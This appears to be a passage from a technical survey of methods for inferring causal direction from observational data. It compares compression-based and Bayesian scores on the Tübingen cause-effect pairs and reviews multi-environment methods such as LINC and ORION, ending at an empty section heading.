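The Tübingen cause-effect pairs are the main source of real data for these methods. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* describes 100 pairs from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine, engineering and economics. Five of these pairs contain multidimensional variables, so most tests use the other 95. The collection grew out of eight data sets for a 2008 competition, and *Active learning of causal probability trees* (2022) used 108 pairs.

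For most pairs nobody could run an experiment, so the compilers decided the direction from what the variables mean. They count a sea snail's age as a cause of its length, since shortening a snail by surgery would not make it younger. But biologists infer the age from the rings in the shell, and changing a snail's length might change the number of rings. Other cases are less clear. The compilers count age as a cause of hourly wages, but note that a young worker may not earn in 20 years what an older colleague earns now, because the economy will have changed. In three pairs, they count the stock return of one Hong Kong company as the cause of another's.

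Many pairs are closely related. Four of the data sets supply 33 of the 100 pairs, and eight pairs relate the latitude of a country's capital to life expectancy, for men or women in different periods. A method that gets one of these right will probably get the others right. The compilers therefore gave the pairs from each data set equal weights that add up to one, so each of the seven snail pairs counts for one seventh. The collection then counts as roughly 37 independent pairs.

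| Method | Pairs | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on the most confident decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISC | 95 | 67% | 100% for the top 22%, 80% for the top 45% |
| ORIGO | 95 | 58% | 75% for the top 8%, 70% for the top 21% |
| SLOPE | 98 | 81.7% | 100% for the top 34 pairs, 90% for the top 72 |
| SLOPPY | 99 | Close to three rival methods | One error in the top 31%, at least 95% for the top 40% |

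If we treat each accuracy as a share of 37 independent decisions, a fair coin would match ORIGO about one time in four, CISC about one time in 40 and SLOPE about one time in 10,000. ORIGO's result is therefore weak evidence that it beats chance, especially since Budhathoki and Vreeken tried several ways of cutting the measurements into intervals and reported the best. SLOPE's result is very unlikely to be luck, so it must reflect some real feature of the pairs.

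That feature may be the spread of each variable within its range. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* tested a score that uses only the ratio s. The score was one of the best in its family on the Tübingen pairs but did no better than chance on simulated data. SLOPE chose a straight line for 54.6 percent of the real data, and Marx found that allowing only straight lines lowered its accuracy by only a few percentage points. Many causes in the collection, such as the hour of the day or the day of the year, cover their range fairly evenly because of how people collected the data. A method can then identify the cause without using any information about the mechanism.

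Rounding is another such feature. CISC treats every distinct number as a separate category, so its decisions on these pairs depend entirely on how often the recorded values repeat. Adding a tiny amount of noise to every measurement would remove the repeats, making the two codes the same length and leaving CISC unable to decide any pair. SLOPE's local curves also need repeated values, and a version without them reached only about 73 percent.

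Marx tested whether the local curves fit patterns that are not there. With 1,000 observations, SLOPE used no local curves when X had 75 or more distinct values, which suggests that it is conservative. But this does not show that repeated values indicate the causal direction outside this collection. *Causal Inference on Multivariate and Mixed-Type Data* (2017) extends the approach to variables of different types. It sets the precision of a measurement by the k-th smallest gap between neighbouring values, to make the method less sensitive to outliers.

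The compilers of the pairs had already tested other methods by rescaling each variable to a standard deviation of 1 and adding noise with a standard deviation of one billionth. For some variants of a method called information-geometric causal inference, accuracy fell to chance or below. Accuracy barely changed for tests for additive noise that used a robust measure of dependence, and the original such test was right for 63 percent of the pairs, give or take 10 points. An older score based on message length, similar to the compression methods, did hardly better than chance.

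The results ranked by confidence look more impressive than the overall accuracies because all four methods do better on the pairs they rank highest. For CISC and ORIGO, confidence is the difference in bits, which tends to grow with the number of observations. Pairs from the same data set often have the same number of observations, so the 21 pairs at the top of CISC's ranking may include several that are nearly the same test. SLOPE divides the difference by the number of bits needed to encode X and Y separately, which makes data sets of different sizes easier to compare. Marx used a threshold on this measure to set aside 32 uncertain decisions, 17 of which were wrong. The remaining decisions were 95.2 percent accurate.

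All these figures are harder to interpret because researchers have known the pairs and their answers for years and designed later methods with them in mind. Marx introduced local curves partly because many of the real data sets contain repeated values. For SLOPPY, Marx rescaled the Tübingen variables by their range but the simulated variables by their standard deviation, knowing that the simulated causes were close to normally distributed. Marx also switched from BIC to AIC for the Tübingen pairs because BIC mostly selected straight lines. Each choice has a reason, but together they make lower accuracy on new pairs likely.

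Information-geometric causal inference reached an accuracy of about 80 percent on an early version of the collection but did much less well on the larger one, where the compilers also used stricter weights. The compilers estimated that, after comparing 37 methods, they would need about 120 independent pairs for an accuracy of 65 percent to be statistically significant. They urged researchers to collect more pairs before developing more methods.

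New methods have nevertheless kept appearing. *Latent Instrumental Variables as Priors in Causal Inference based on Independence* (2020) reports 83.2 percent on the same 100 pairs. *Causal Discovery and Classification Using Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2024) bases its causal measure on a standard compression technique and validates it on artificial data.

Marx also tested SLOPE on ten new pairs from materials science, and it was right on nine. Two methods that look for additive noise were right on only four and five, while another method based on independent mechanisms was right on all ten. The compilers had asked for fresh evidence of this kind. But all ten pairs have the same effect, the energy difference between two crystal structures of a material, measured on the same 82 materials. They are therefore far from ten independent tests, and would count as one under the Tübingen weighting.

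## Tests by Bayesian marginal likelihood

SLOPE, SLOPPY and similar methods use codes that their designers chose by hand, for example with a fixed number of bits for each parameter. A Bayesian approach instead derives the code from stated assumptions. The researcher assigns each mechanism a prior, a probability distribution over the forms it might take, and these priors determine how many bits it takes to encode each possible dataset.

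### Marginal likelihood as a code length

The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model gives the data after averaging over its parameters θ under the prior:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ) p(θ) dθ

A sender and a receiver who share the model and the prior can transmit the data in −log₂ p(data | model) bits. This is also a prequential code, in which each prediction comes from updating the prior on the items already sent. As Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024) explain in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, the marginal likelihood balances fit against complexity without describing the parameters separately:

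−log₂ p(data | model) = average of −log₂ p(data | θ) under the posterior + KL(posterior ‖ prior)

The posterior is the prior after updating on the data. The KL term, which is never negative, measures in bits how far the posterior is from the prior, and it penalizes the model's complexity.

The Bayes factor compares two causal directions by dividing their marginal likelihoods, and its logarithm is the difference between the two code lengths. If both directions were equally probable beforehand, a code that is 10 bits shorter for one direction means odds of 1,024 to one in favor of that direction.

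In the earlier example, a coin assigned four of eight patients to a drug, and two of the treated patients recovered while none of the others did. Suppose the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each probability in the model. A list of n yes-or-no outcomes with k yeses then has a marginal likelihood of 1 divided by (n + 1) times the number of lists of length n with k yeses. With treatment first, the marginal likelihood is 1/630 × 1/30 × 1/5 = 1/94,500, or 16.5 bits. With recovery first, it is 1/252 × 1/3 × 1/105 = 1/79,380, or 16.3 bits. The Bayes factor favours the wrong direction, as CISC did, but only by 1.19 to one, which lowers the probability that treatment is the cause from 50 to 46 percent.

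### From independent mechanisms to factorized priors

Dhir and colleagues start from a weakness of maximum likelihood, which scores a model by its best-fitting parameters. If the models for X→Y and Y→X are flexible enough to represent any joint distribution, they can fit the data equally well and get the same score. The usual remedy is to restrict the models, for example to additive noise, so that the wrong direction fits worse. But real data may not satisfy the restriction in either direction.

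Two earlier Bayesian tests assumed additive noise, and Dhir and colleagues point out that the fit alone can then identify the causal direction. *Gaussian Process Networks* (Friedman, 2013; first published with Iftach Nachman in 2000) used marginal likelihoods to learn causal graphs, with a Gaussian process as the prior on each function. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, typically one in which nearby inputs tend to give similar outputs. *A Bayesian Model for Bivariate Causal Inference* (Kurthen and Enßlin, 2018) also put a flexible prior on the distribution of the cause, by counting observations in bins and letting the logarithm of the expected counts vary smoothly. Stegle and colleagues had dropped the additive noise assumption in 2010 with a method called GPI, but they justified it informally by Kolmogorov complexity, which left the role of the prior unclear.

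Dhir and colleagues keep the flexible models and express the independence of mechanisms through the prior. If the mechanisms share no information, learning P(X) exactly should not change anyone's beliefs about P(Y | X). The prior for X→Y must therefore factorize:

π(P(X), P(Y | X)) = π(P(X)) × π(P(Y | X))

The model for Y→X has a factorized prior over P(Y) and P(X | Y) in the same way.

A prior over the causal pieces also implies a prior over the anticausal pieces, and this implied prior usually does not factorize. In the drug example, let t be the probability of treatment and r the probability of recovery. Let d be the probability that a recovered patient had the drug, and e the same probability for a patient who did not recover. If t and the two recovery probabilities have independent uniform priors, the implied prior density of the anticausal numbers is

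r(1 − r) / [t(1 − t)], where t = rd + (1 − r)e

Since t depends on r, d and e together, this density is not a product of separate factors. For instance, if nearly everyone recovers, either both groups recover well or nearly everyone is in the group that does. The second possibility makes d more likely to be close to 0 or 1, so learning r changes beliefs about d.

Dhir and colleagues proved that two equally flexible models give every dataset the same marginal likelihood only if both priors still factorize after this translation. If either prior does not, some datasets have different marginal likelihoods under the two models, so the Bayes factor can favor one model where maximum likelihood cannot.

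The preference is correct on average. If the mechanisms are drawn from the prior for X→Y, the expected code length under that model is at most the expected length under the model for Y→X, because no code has a shorter expected length than the one based on the true distribution. This inequality resembles the one between the Kolmogorov complexities, but it involves no unknown constant, and every quantity in it is computable in principle. However, it depends on a particular prior.

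More data do not always strengthen the preference. With a million patients in the same proportions, the Bayes factor would be close to t(1 − t) / [r(1 − r)], which is only 1.33. For equally flexible models with a fixed number of parameters, the Bayes factor generally converges to the ratio of the two prior densities at the true joint distribution. A Gaussian process has no fixed number of parameters, so the Bayes factor can keep growing as data are added.

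### The causal de Finetti theorem

Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022), in *Causal de Finetti*, derive the factorized prior from a condition on the data. They start from exchangeable data, whose probability does not depend on their order. De Finetti's theorem states that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes has the same distribution as if someone had drawn a probability θ at random and then generated each outcome independently with that θ. The theorem is a standard justification for using priors.

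Guo and colleagues consider an infinite exchangeable sequence of pairs (X, Y) and add one condition. For every n, once the first n values of X are known, the next value of X gives no further information about the first n values of Y. For binary variables they proved that

P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ₙ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

Here θ determines the distribution of the cause and ψ determines the mechanism. The prior factorizes into separate distributions μ and ν, so θ and ψ are independent.

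Their example is a hospital where a patient's symptom causes the doctor's diagnosis. Given a patient's symptom, another patient's symptom does not help predict the first patient's diagnosis. But given a patient's diagnosis, other patients' diagnoses usually still help predict the first patient's symptom, because they show how common each symptom is at that hospital.

The theorem also holds for variables with any finite number of values. Guo and colleagues expect it to hold for continuous variables, which is the case Dhir and colleagues need, but have not proved it. The added condition is a version of the independence of mechanisms, so the theorem shows what the principle implies for priors but does not show that the principle is true. A single dataset with fixed mechanisms cannot test the condition, because it is generated from only one draw of θ and ψ. The theorem does not specify the shapes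 of μ and ν, on which the Bayes factor depends.

*On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (Geiger and Kern, 2025) gives an example of a prior that does not factorize. Y equals X plus noise, θ is the average of X, and ψ is the average of the noise. The prior gives θ and ψ each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.75. Observing enough values of X to learn that θ = 1 then raises the expected ψ from 0 to 0.75. This apparent knowledge about the mechanism comes entirely from the prior, since no values of Y have been observed. Geiger and Kern proved that if the prior factorizes, the posterior does too, and values of X alone leave beliefs about the mechanism unchanged.

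### How often the test errs

Suppose that each direction is true half the time and that nature draws the mechanisms from the stated priors. Dhir and colleagues show that choosing the direction with the higher marginal likelihood then gives the wrong answer with probability

P(error) = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for the same set of datasets. It is 0 if the models are identical, in which case the test is no better than guessing, and 1 if no dataset is possible under both. A distance of 0.9 means an error rate of 5 percent. Under these assumptions, no other method can have a lower error rate.

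Dhir and colleagues estimated the error rate for their own model by generating 100 datasets from it, each with 1,000 observations. The test made no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent.

Nature's priors are unknown, so they also derived a bound for the case where the model is wrong. Let P stand for the model's distribution over datasets and Q for the real one. Then

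2 |Q(error) − P(error)| ≤ TV(Q, P when X causes Y) + TV(Q, P when Y causes X)

If both distances are 0.1, the real error rate differs from the calculated one by at most 10 percentage points. But these distances are between distributions over whole datasets, and a mismatch too small to notice in ten observations may be obvious in a thousand. With large datasets, both distances may be close to 1, and the bound then allows any error rate. Benchmarks are therefore needed to assess how well the method works on real data.

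### Results on five benchmarks

Dhir and colleagues used a Gaussian process latent variable model (GPLVM), which models the effect as f(X, W) plus a little normal noise. Here X is the cause, W is a hidden, normally distributed input with a new value for each observation, and f has a Gaussian process prior. Because W can interact with X, the effect's distribution can have several peaks, and its spread can change with the cause. The cause is generated by another function with a Gaussian process prior, whose only input is hidden. Both directions use the same priors, so neither has an advantage before the data are seen.

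The following table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability, in percent, that a random pair in which X is the cause gets a higher score for X→Y than a random pair in which Y is the cause. Guessing gives an AUC of 50. The last two columns show the GPLVM's results when Dhir and colleagues used only one of the two parts of the code.

| Benchmark | Pairs | GPLVM | Best rival | Code for the cause only | Code for the effect given the cause only |
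|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-Cha | Real and simulated, from a competition | 81.9 | 78.6 (PNL) | 44.5 | 61.5 |
| CE-Multi | Noise added or multiplied, before or after the function | 97.7 | 96.0 (CDCI) | 23.3 | 89.7 |
| CE-Net | Functions from random neural networks | 98.9 | 94.3 (CDCI) | 42.6 | 70.3 |
| CE-Gauss | Functions drawn from Gaussian processes | 89.3 | 91.8 (CDCI) | 83.1 | 21.7 |
| CE-Tueb | 99 Tübingen pairs | 78.3 | 76.6 (CGNN) | 75.7 | 36.2 |

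PNL allows a further distortion after the noise is added. CDCI selects the direction in which the shape of the conditional distribution varies least. CGNN trains neural networks to generate the data in each direction.

The GPLVM leads on four of the five benchmarks, and no rival does well on all of them. It also scored 100 on a separate set of pairs with additive noise, so its flexibility did not hurt its score there. On CE-Gauss it ties with CGNN and trails CDCI, GPI (90.2) and a test for additive noise (90.7). This is surprising because the functions in CE-Gauss come from Gaussian processes with a hidden noise input, much as in the GPLVM. The difference is small, however, and CDCI's figure for each benchmark is the best of five variants. On the Tübingen pairs the GPLVM's lead is also too small to be meaningful, because the standard error would be almost 5 points even if all 99 pairs were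 independent.

The last two columns nearly mirror each other on several benchmarks because the models are flexible. Both directions fit the joint distribution about equally well, so a variable that takes few bits to encode on its own must leave more bits for the other one. The small difference that remains after the two parts nearly cancel decides the direction. On CE-Net, neither part alone scores above 71, but together they reach 98.9. This is good evidence that the whole code contains information about the direction that neither part has alone.

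The real data give much weaker support. On the Tübingen pairs, the code for the cause alone already scores 75.7, and adding the mechanism raises the score by less than 3 points. The GPLVM may therefore be picking the variable with the more compressible distribution, much as SLOPE may pick the one that covers its range more evenly.

### Priors that score both directions alike

Some factorized priors still factorize after translation, and both directions then have the same marginal likelihood for any data. This happens in the drug example if the prior on the first variable is changed from uniform to one with density 6p(1 − p), which slightly favours even splits. Both directions then have a marginal likelihood of exactly 1/69,300.

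Researchers often choose such score-equivalent priors deliberately. In *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks*, Heckerman (2013, first presented in 1995) lists likelihood equivalence among the common assumptions for learning networks and holds that it can suit causal networks too. Under this assumption, data cannot favour one Markov equivalent graph over another. This is reasonable if one wants only conditional independences to count as evidence, but it rules out finding the causal direction between two variables.

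For linear relations with normal noise, Dhir and colleagues cite a proof that essentially only one family of priors, the normal-Wishart, factorizes in both directions. Other priors can favour one direction, but only by using the variances. If the prior favours causes with variance near 1, changing the units from metres to feet can reverse the answer. Dhir and colleagues therefore rescale both variables to mean 0 and variance 1. The slope then equals the correlation r in both directions and the noise variance is 1 − r², so using the same prior for both directions gives them exactly equal marginal likelihoods. This is correct because the distribution has no asymmetry in this case.

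### Sensitivity to the code and to approximations

Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, replaced the Gaussian processes with small neural networks. In their method, COMIC, a network predicts the mean and standard deviation of the effect from the cause. They also reran the GPLVM on 13 benchmarks. COMIC was more accurate on seven, tied on five and less accurate on one, CE-Multi. It identified the causal direction correctly for 87 percent of the Tübingen pairs, compared with 70 percent for the GPLVM.

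COMIC rescales both variables to mean 0 and variance 1, then encodes the cause with a standard normal distribution. This takes the same number of bits for either variable, so the decision depends entirely on the code for the effect given the cause. On the same real pairs, the GPLVM got most of its score from the code for the cause, and its code for the effect given the cause did worse than chance on its own. The two methods are based on the same principle but succeed for different reasons. COMIC also allows only normal noise around the mean, so part of its success may come from one direction fitting this restricted model better, as in tests for additive noise. Fit does not explain all of its success, because its performance fell substantially when Tran and colleagues left out the code length of the network.

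They also tried other codes for the cause:

| Code for the cause | SIM (simulated) | CE-Cha | Tübingen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Mixture of normals | 98% | 85% | 91% |
| Uniform, as in SLOPE | 59% | 79% | 80% |

No code is best on all three benchmarks, so choosing the prior after seeing such results would raise the same doubts as the adjustments to SLOPPY did about how well the method would work on new pairs.

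It is also a problem that nobody can compute the marginal likelihood exactly for these models. Both methods use a variational approximation, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q. According to Tran and colleagues, this makes the code too long by KL(q ‖ posterior) bits. If the excess is larger for the true direction, it can outweigh the real difference between the directions and reverse the answer. In wide networks, q can stay close to the prior regardless of the data. When Tran and colleagues increased the hidden layer from 20 to 500 units, accuracy on the Tübingen pairs fell from 87 to 64 percent. Dhir and colleagues make another approximation by choosing the settings of the Gaussian processes, such as their smoothness, to maximize the score instead of averaging over them. These settings therefore add no bits to the code, though there are few of them compared with the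 number of observations.

In *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026) use a different prior, which favours short formulas. They sample equations for each variable from the posterior distribution and score a possible cause by the share of sampled equations that contain it. They report that this method matches and often beats specialized methods, including on pairs of variables that influence each other over time. Averaging over many equations avoids relying on one selected model, but the result still depends on which formulas the prior makes probable.

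Dhir and colleagues, Kurthen and Enßlin, and Tran and colleagues all assume that a hidden common cause does not explain the whole relation between X and Y. The Bayes factor compares only X→Y with Y→X, so it can strongly favour one of them even if neither is true. Tran and colleagues tested simulated pairs in which X caused Y and a hidden variable affected both. COMIC identified the correct direction for 93 percent of these pairs and the GPLVM for 79 percent. Because X caused Y in these pairs, the results do not show how either method behaves when neither variable causes the other.

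## Tests on data from several environments

The earlier tests used a single dataset for each pair of variables, so they could not show whether mechanisms stay fixed when the setting changes. With several environments, a causal description can reuse the same mechanism across them. Liang and colleagues note that such a mechanism needs compressing only once. Four methods are designed to recover one causal graph from several environments when it is not known in advance which mechanisms changed. One counts changes, and the other three measure description length.

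### Counting changes

Perry and colleagues rate candidate graphs with the Mechanism Shift Score. For each variable and each pair of environments, a graph's score goes up by 1 if the variable's distribution, given its direct causes in that graph, differs between the two environments. The method assumes the Markov equivalence class is known and picks the graph in it with the lowest score.

Suppose every mechanism has the same probability ρ of differing between two environments. Perry and colleagues proved that, for an even number n of environments, the true graph is the only one with the lowest score with probability at least

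1 − M (1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2)

where M is the number of graphs in the class. Three variables that are all connected have six possible graphs. If ρ is 0.5, a 98 percent guarantee takes 40 environments, and if ρ is 0.1 or 0.9, it takes 122. The bound is loose because the proof uses only n/2 of the pairs, which is 20 out of 780 for 40 environments.

Perry and colleagues tested the score on random graphs with six variables. Each variable was a sum of nonlinear functions of its causes plus noise, and in each environment a random subset of the variables got new weights and new noise. They compared the score with pooled PC, which runs the classical independence tests on all the data at once, with the environment as an extra variable. When both methods were given perfect information about which distributions differed, the score recovered the whole graph given enough environments, while pooled PC recovered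 only the equivalence class, because with many environments every mechanism changes somewhere in the pooled data. As the bound predicts, the score oriented fewer arrows when changes were very rare or very common.

Real data require a statistical test for each comparison. With three environments of 500 observations each, a test that assumes linear relations did clearly worse than a kernel test, which can detect other kinds of dependence. Perry and colleagues also tried a soft version of the score, which adds 1 minus the test's p-value instead of 0 or 1. This version oriented more arrows but got more of them wrong.

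In one experiment with two variables, both mechanisms changed, so the number of changed mechanisms should have been the same for both causal directions. But the noise was multiplied instead of added, and the tests detected the change in P(cause) while often missing the one in P(effect | cause), so the score could still find the correct direction. A correct answer from this method is therefore weak evidence that few mechanisms changed.

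### Encoding a shared graph and its interventions

Mian, Kamp and Vreeken (2023) introduced the ORION method in *Information-Theoretic Causal Discovery and Intervention Detection over Multiple Environments*. ORION encodes, in order, one graph for all environments, a list of interventions for each environment, the functions that connect the variables, and the deviations from those functions. In ORION, an intervention always removes arrows from the graph. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from all its causes, and a soft one from some of them.

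Interventions take few bits to describe. With ten variables, it takes about 3.3 bits to say how many variables an intervention affected and another 3.3 to name one of them. If that variable has two causes, saying that it lost both takes 1 more bit, for a total of about 8. ORION can therefore keep an arrow that most environments support and record the exceptions as interventions.

ORION encodes every function again in each environment, even if the function has not changed. It shortens the description by sharing arrows across environments, so it does not test whether reusing whole mechanisms would shorten it. It also cannot record that a function changed while its arrows stayed the same.

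ORION also does not need changes between environments to find the direction of an arrow. Colliders determine some directions, and for the rest Mian and colleagues assume that the noise is close to zero, as in the theorem behind SLOPPY. If this assumption fails, their theorem guarantees only the equivalence class. The theorems also require scoring every possible graph, whereas ORION adds and removes one arrow at a time.

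Mian and colleagues measured error as the share of variable pairs for which the inferred graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention. In simulations with ten variables and no interventions, ORION's error was 45 percent with three environments and 43 percent with nine. The error of LiNGAM, a method that assumes linear relations, was 58 and 52 percent. ORION was also the best of the methods when each environment had its own interventions.

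They also tested whether ORION could tell which variables the interventions had targeted, which is the most direct test of whether compression separates fixed mechanisms from changed ones. ORION's average F1 score, which combines the share of reported targets that are real with the share of real targets that are reported, was 0.63. This was about twice the score of LiNGAM and of a method that extends PC to several environments. So ORION recovers much of what changed, but makes many mistakes even on simulated data.

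A further test used REGED, a simulation of gene activity in lung cancer. Mian and colleagues took two parts of its network, with 5 and 15 genes, and divided the data at random into three environments of 250 samples. In a second version, they sorted the samples by one gene's activity before dividing them. ORION again did best overall. But neither version changed how the genes work, because sorting only affects which samples are in each environment. The results show that ORION can handle realistic functions and biased samples, but they provide little evidence about its ability to find changed mechanisms.

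### Grouping environments that share a function

Another approach allows a variable several versions of its mechanism and works out which environments share a version. *Discovering Invariant and Changing Mechanisms from Data* (Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2022) does this with VARIO, a method that uses functions of a fixed form. VARIO counts a set of variables as the causes of Y if the functions that predict Y from them have short descriptions in all environments. Two environments share a function if describing it once saves more bits than the poorer fit adds.

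The same researchers then developed LINC, in *Learning Causal Models under Independent Changes* (2023), which uses Gaussian processes instead of functions of a fixed form. For each variable and each group of environments, it fits one function f from the causes to the variable and charges

−log P(data | f) + ‖f‖² + ½ log det(I + K/σ²)

The first term is the description length of the data given the function. The second grows as the function becomes more irregular. The third is the extra length that comes from using such a flexible class of functions. In it, K measures how similar the input values are to one another, and σ² is the noise variance. LINC adds up these terms for all variables and groups, and picks the graph and the groupings with the lowest total.

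LINC assumes that the grouping for one variable is independent of the grouping for any other, not that few mechanisms change. To see why this is enough, suppose the shop from the parcel example has branches in many countries. Each branch has one of two sending habits and one of two carriers with different delay probabilities. If habits and carriers are independent, all four combinations occur. The causal description needs two versions of P(X) and two of P(Y | X), or four pieces. P(Y) and P(X | Y) each depend on both the habit and the carrier, so the anticausal description needs two times two versions of each, or eight pieces.

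The argument needs many environments because independent groupings can coincide by chance. With two countries, the habits and carriers might both differ or both be the same, and then the two descriptions need the same number of pieces. If habits and carriers each have two equally likely versions, their groupings coincide half the time with two countries, 6 percent of the time with five and 0.2 percent of the time with ten. Mameche and colleagues proved that the probability of finding the right graph and groupings approaches 1 as the number of environments grows. They calculated that 20 environments are enough to orient up to 10,000 arrows with high probability if each mechanism has two equally common versions.

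Recovering the groupings as well is harder when some versions are rare. The theorem for a limited number of environments requires at least 6 environments if every mechanism has two equally common versions, but at least 461 if the rarest version occurs in a tenth of the environments. The guarantee is weak at these minimums and improves as environments are added. It also requires the number of versions to stay fixed, so new data must come from the same hospitals, for example, not new ones.

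The search also takes a lot of computation. There are 52 ways to group five environments and 115,975 ways to group ten. With 20 environments, an exhaustive search did not finish within a day, so Mameche and colleagues developed a faster version that compares environments in pairs and then clusters them. On graphs with three variables, this version oriented every arrow correctly when given more than 15 environments.

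### What the simulations test

Mameche and colleagues generated most of their data as Perry and colleagues did, with six variables, five environments and two changed mechanisms in each environment. They compared LINC with the Mechanism Shift Score and Minimal Changes, which counts changes in the coefficients of linear models. All three methods found every direction when there were enough environments, variables and changes. LINC's lead was largest with few environments or small graphs.

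Part of this lead comes from LINC's assumption of additive noise, which can reveal the causal direction even in a single dataset. When no mechanism changed, LINC still oriented many arrows correctly, while its rivals learned little beyond the equivalence class. Mameche and colleagues also tested LINC with every mechanism changing in every environment, to show that it does not need sparse changes. But in that case all variables group the environments the same way, with each environment on its own, so reversing an arrow adds no versions of any mechanism. This violates LINC's assumption that mechanisms change independently, and any arrows it orients correctly must be due to the additive noise.

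The simulations also satisfy the methods' assumptions by design. A random number generator picks which mechanisms change in each environment, so the changes are independent, and the researchers decide how many there are. All the methods in this comparison start from the true equivalence class and only have to choose the directions of the edges. The results show that the scores work when their assumptions hold, but not how often those assumptions hold in nature.

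A somewhat more realistic test used SERGIO, a program that simulates how genes regulate one another. Mameche and colleagues generated one dataset without interventions and one for each gene with that gene held fixed, as in a knockout experiment. LINC did best, especially with few datasets. Minimal Changes also did well despite using linear models, and roughly matched pooled PC. The Mechanism Shift Score did poorly, even though the changes were about as sparse as possible, with any two datasets differing in at most two mechanisms. Mameche and colleagues attribute this to the hard interventions. Sparse changes are therefore not enough if the statistical tests work poorly for the kind of change involved.

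*SpaceTime* (2025) extends this kind of scoring to time series, where mechanisms may change over time as well as between places. It also uses Gaussian processes, and searches the deviations from the fitted functions for the times when mechanisms change.

### Fixed functions with changing noise

Changes between environments need not be sparse or independent to reveal a causal graph. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term. It proves that three environments, a base one and two auxiliary ones, are enough to reveal the graph for any number of variables, provided that the functions are the same in all environments and the distribution of every noise term changes.

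Suppose X causes Y. Subtracting the log joint density in the first auxiliary environment from that in the base environment, and differentiating with respect to Y, gives a product of two factors. The first is how fast the noise in Y changes with Y when X is fixed, and the second describes how the noise distribution differs between the environments. The first factor depends only on the function that generates Y, so it is the same for the second auxiliary environment. Dividing the derivative for one auxiliary environment by the derivative for the other cancels this factor and leaves a ratio that depends only on the noise in Y, which is independent of X. The corresponding ratio of derivatives with respect to X generally depends on both noise terms and therefore on Y. The method uses this asymmetry to identify the effect, and can then remove that variable and repeat the procedure on the rest.

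These assumptions are almost the reverse of LINC's, which allow the functions to change but keep the noise the same. They are also incompatible with sparse mechanism shift, because new noise changes a mechanism even if its function stays the same. Every mechanism then differs between the base environment and the others, so counting changes would not help identify the causal graph. A gene knockout would violate Montagna and Locatello's assumption that functions stay fixed, because it replaces the function that determines the gene's expression. Their result also requires that a variable and its causes determine its noise, and that there are no hidden common causes.

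Montagna and Locatello tested the idea on simulated graphs of 3 to 20 variables, with 3,000 observations per environment. On average, half of the functions were linear, and the rest came from random neural networks. The method's ordering of the variables contradicted about 10 percent of the arrows for 3 variables and 30 percent for 20, while a random ordering would contradict half. Four rival methods did no better than random, but all four were designed for data from a single environment. The experiment shows that the extra environments help, but not whether this method is better than LINC or the Mechanism Shift Score. They present the method as a check on their theory, not as a practical tool.

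### Protein signalling in human immune cells

Few real datasets have several environments and a known causal graph. Researchers have repeatedly used one that contains the levels of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells, under nine experimental conditions with about 700 to 900 cells each. In many of these conditions, the experimenters added compounds that activate or inhibit particular molecules. The usual reference graph has 17 arrows, and its equivalence class does not determine the direction of any of them.

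Mameche and colleagues gave four methods this equivalence class and compared the directions they chose with the reference. The last column of the table recalculates F1 from the counts, treating every true arrow that a method failed to report as missed:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Published F1 | Recalculated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 14 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mechanism Shift Score | 12 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
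| Pooled PC | 15 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimal Changes | 17 | 16 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The counts for the last two methods add up to more than 17, apparently because an arrow without a direction counts once as right and once as wrong. If so, Minimal Changes oriented only one arrow, and pooled PC oriented 11, nine of them correctly. The published scores for LINC and the Mechanism Shift Score fit their counts only if a reversed arrow does not also count as a missed one. The scores for the other two methods do count missed arrows. With the same formula for all four, LINC still comes first, but pooled PC overtakes the Mechanism Shift Score.

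Choosing the direction of one arrow often forces several others, because a graph in the equivalence class cannot contain loops or new colliders. The 17 directions therefore can't be treated as separate coin tosses, which would give 14 or more correct about once in 157 attempts. The difference between 14 and 12 correct arrows is also too small to show that assuming independent changes works better than counting them.

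The reference graph is uncertain. The researchers who collected the data inferred it partly from these same measurements, and Perry and colleagues caution against treating it as the truth. Their method reversed the arrow between the molecules PIP2 and PIP3, which biologists believe influence each other in both directions. It also reversed the arrow between the proteins Raf and Mek, as several other methods do. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be errors in the reference graph, or may result from feedback, which a graph without loops cannot represent.

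The same data show directly how sparse real changes are. In the graph that Perry and colleagues selected, on average about 8.9 of the 11 mechanisms differ between two environments. This satisfies their weak formal condition for sparsity, but it is far more than a few changes. If each compound had changed only one mechanism, no two environments would differ in more than two. No other choice of edge directions within the equivalence class gives a lower count.

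The true number of mechanisms that differ may be lower. Perry and colleagues warn that violating their assumptions can make unchanged mechanisms appear to change, and feedback or hidden causes could do this here. Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2024) show in *Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts* that the pattern of changes across variables can reveal which variables share a hidden cause. Also, an unchanged mechanism adds about one half to the soft score on average, so if 8.9 is a soft score, the number of mechanisms that really differ is closer to 7.

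Even at 8.9, some reuse is possible, because a typical mechanism would be the same in about 7 of the 36 pairs of environments. That is roughly what would happen if the nine environments shared four or five versions of the mechanism. A code that stored each version once would need about half as many descriptions as one that described the mechanism anew in every environment. But a wrong graph would also allow some reuse, and when changes are this common, the causal graph's advantage may be small.

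## Experiments on how fast causal and anticausal models adapt

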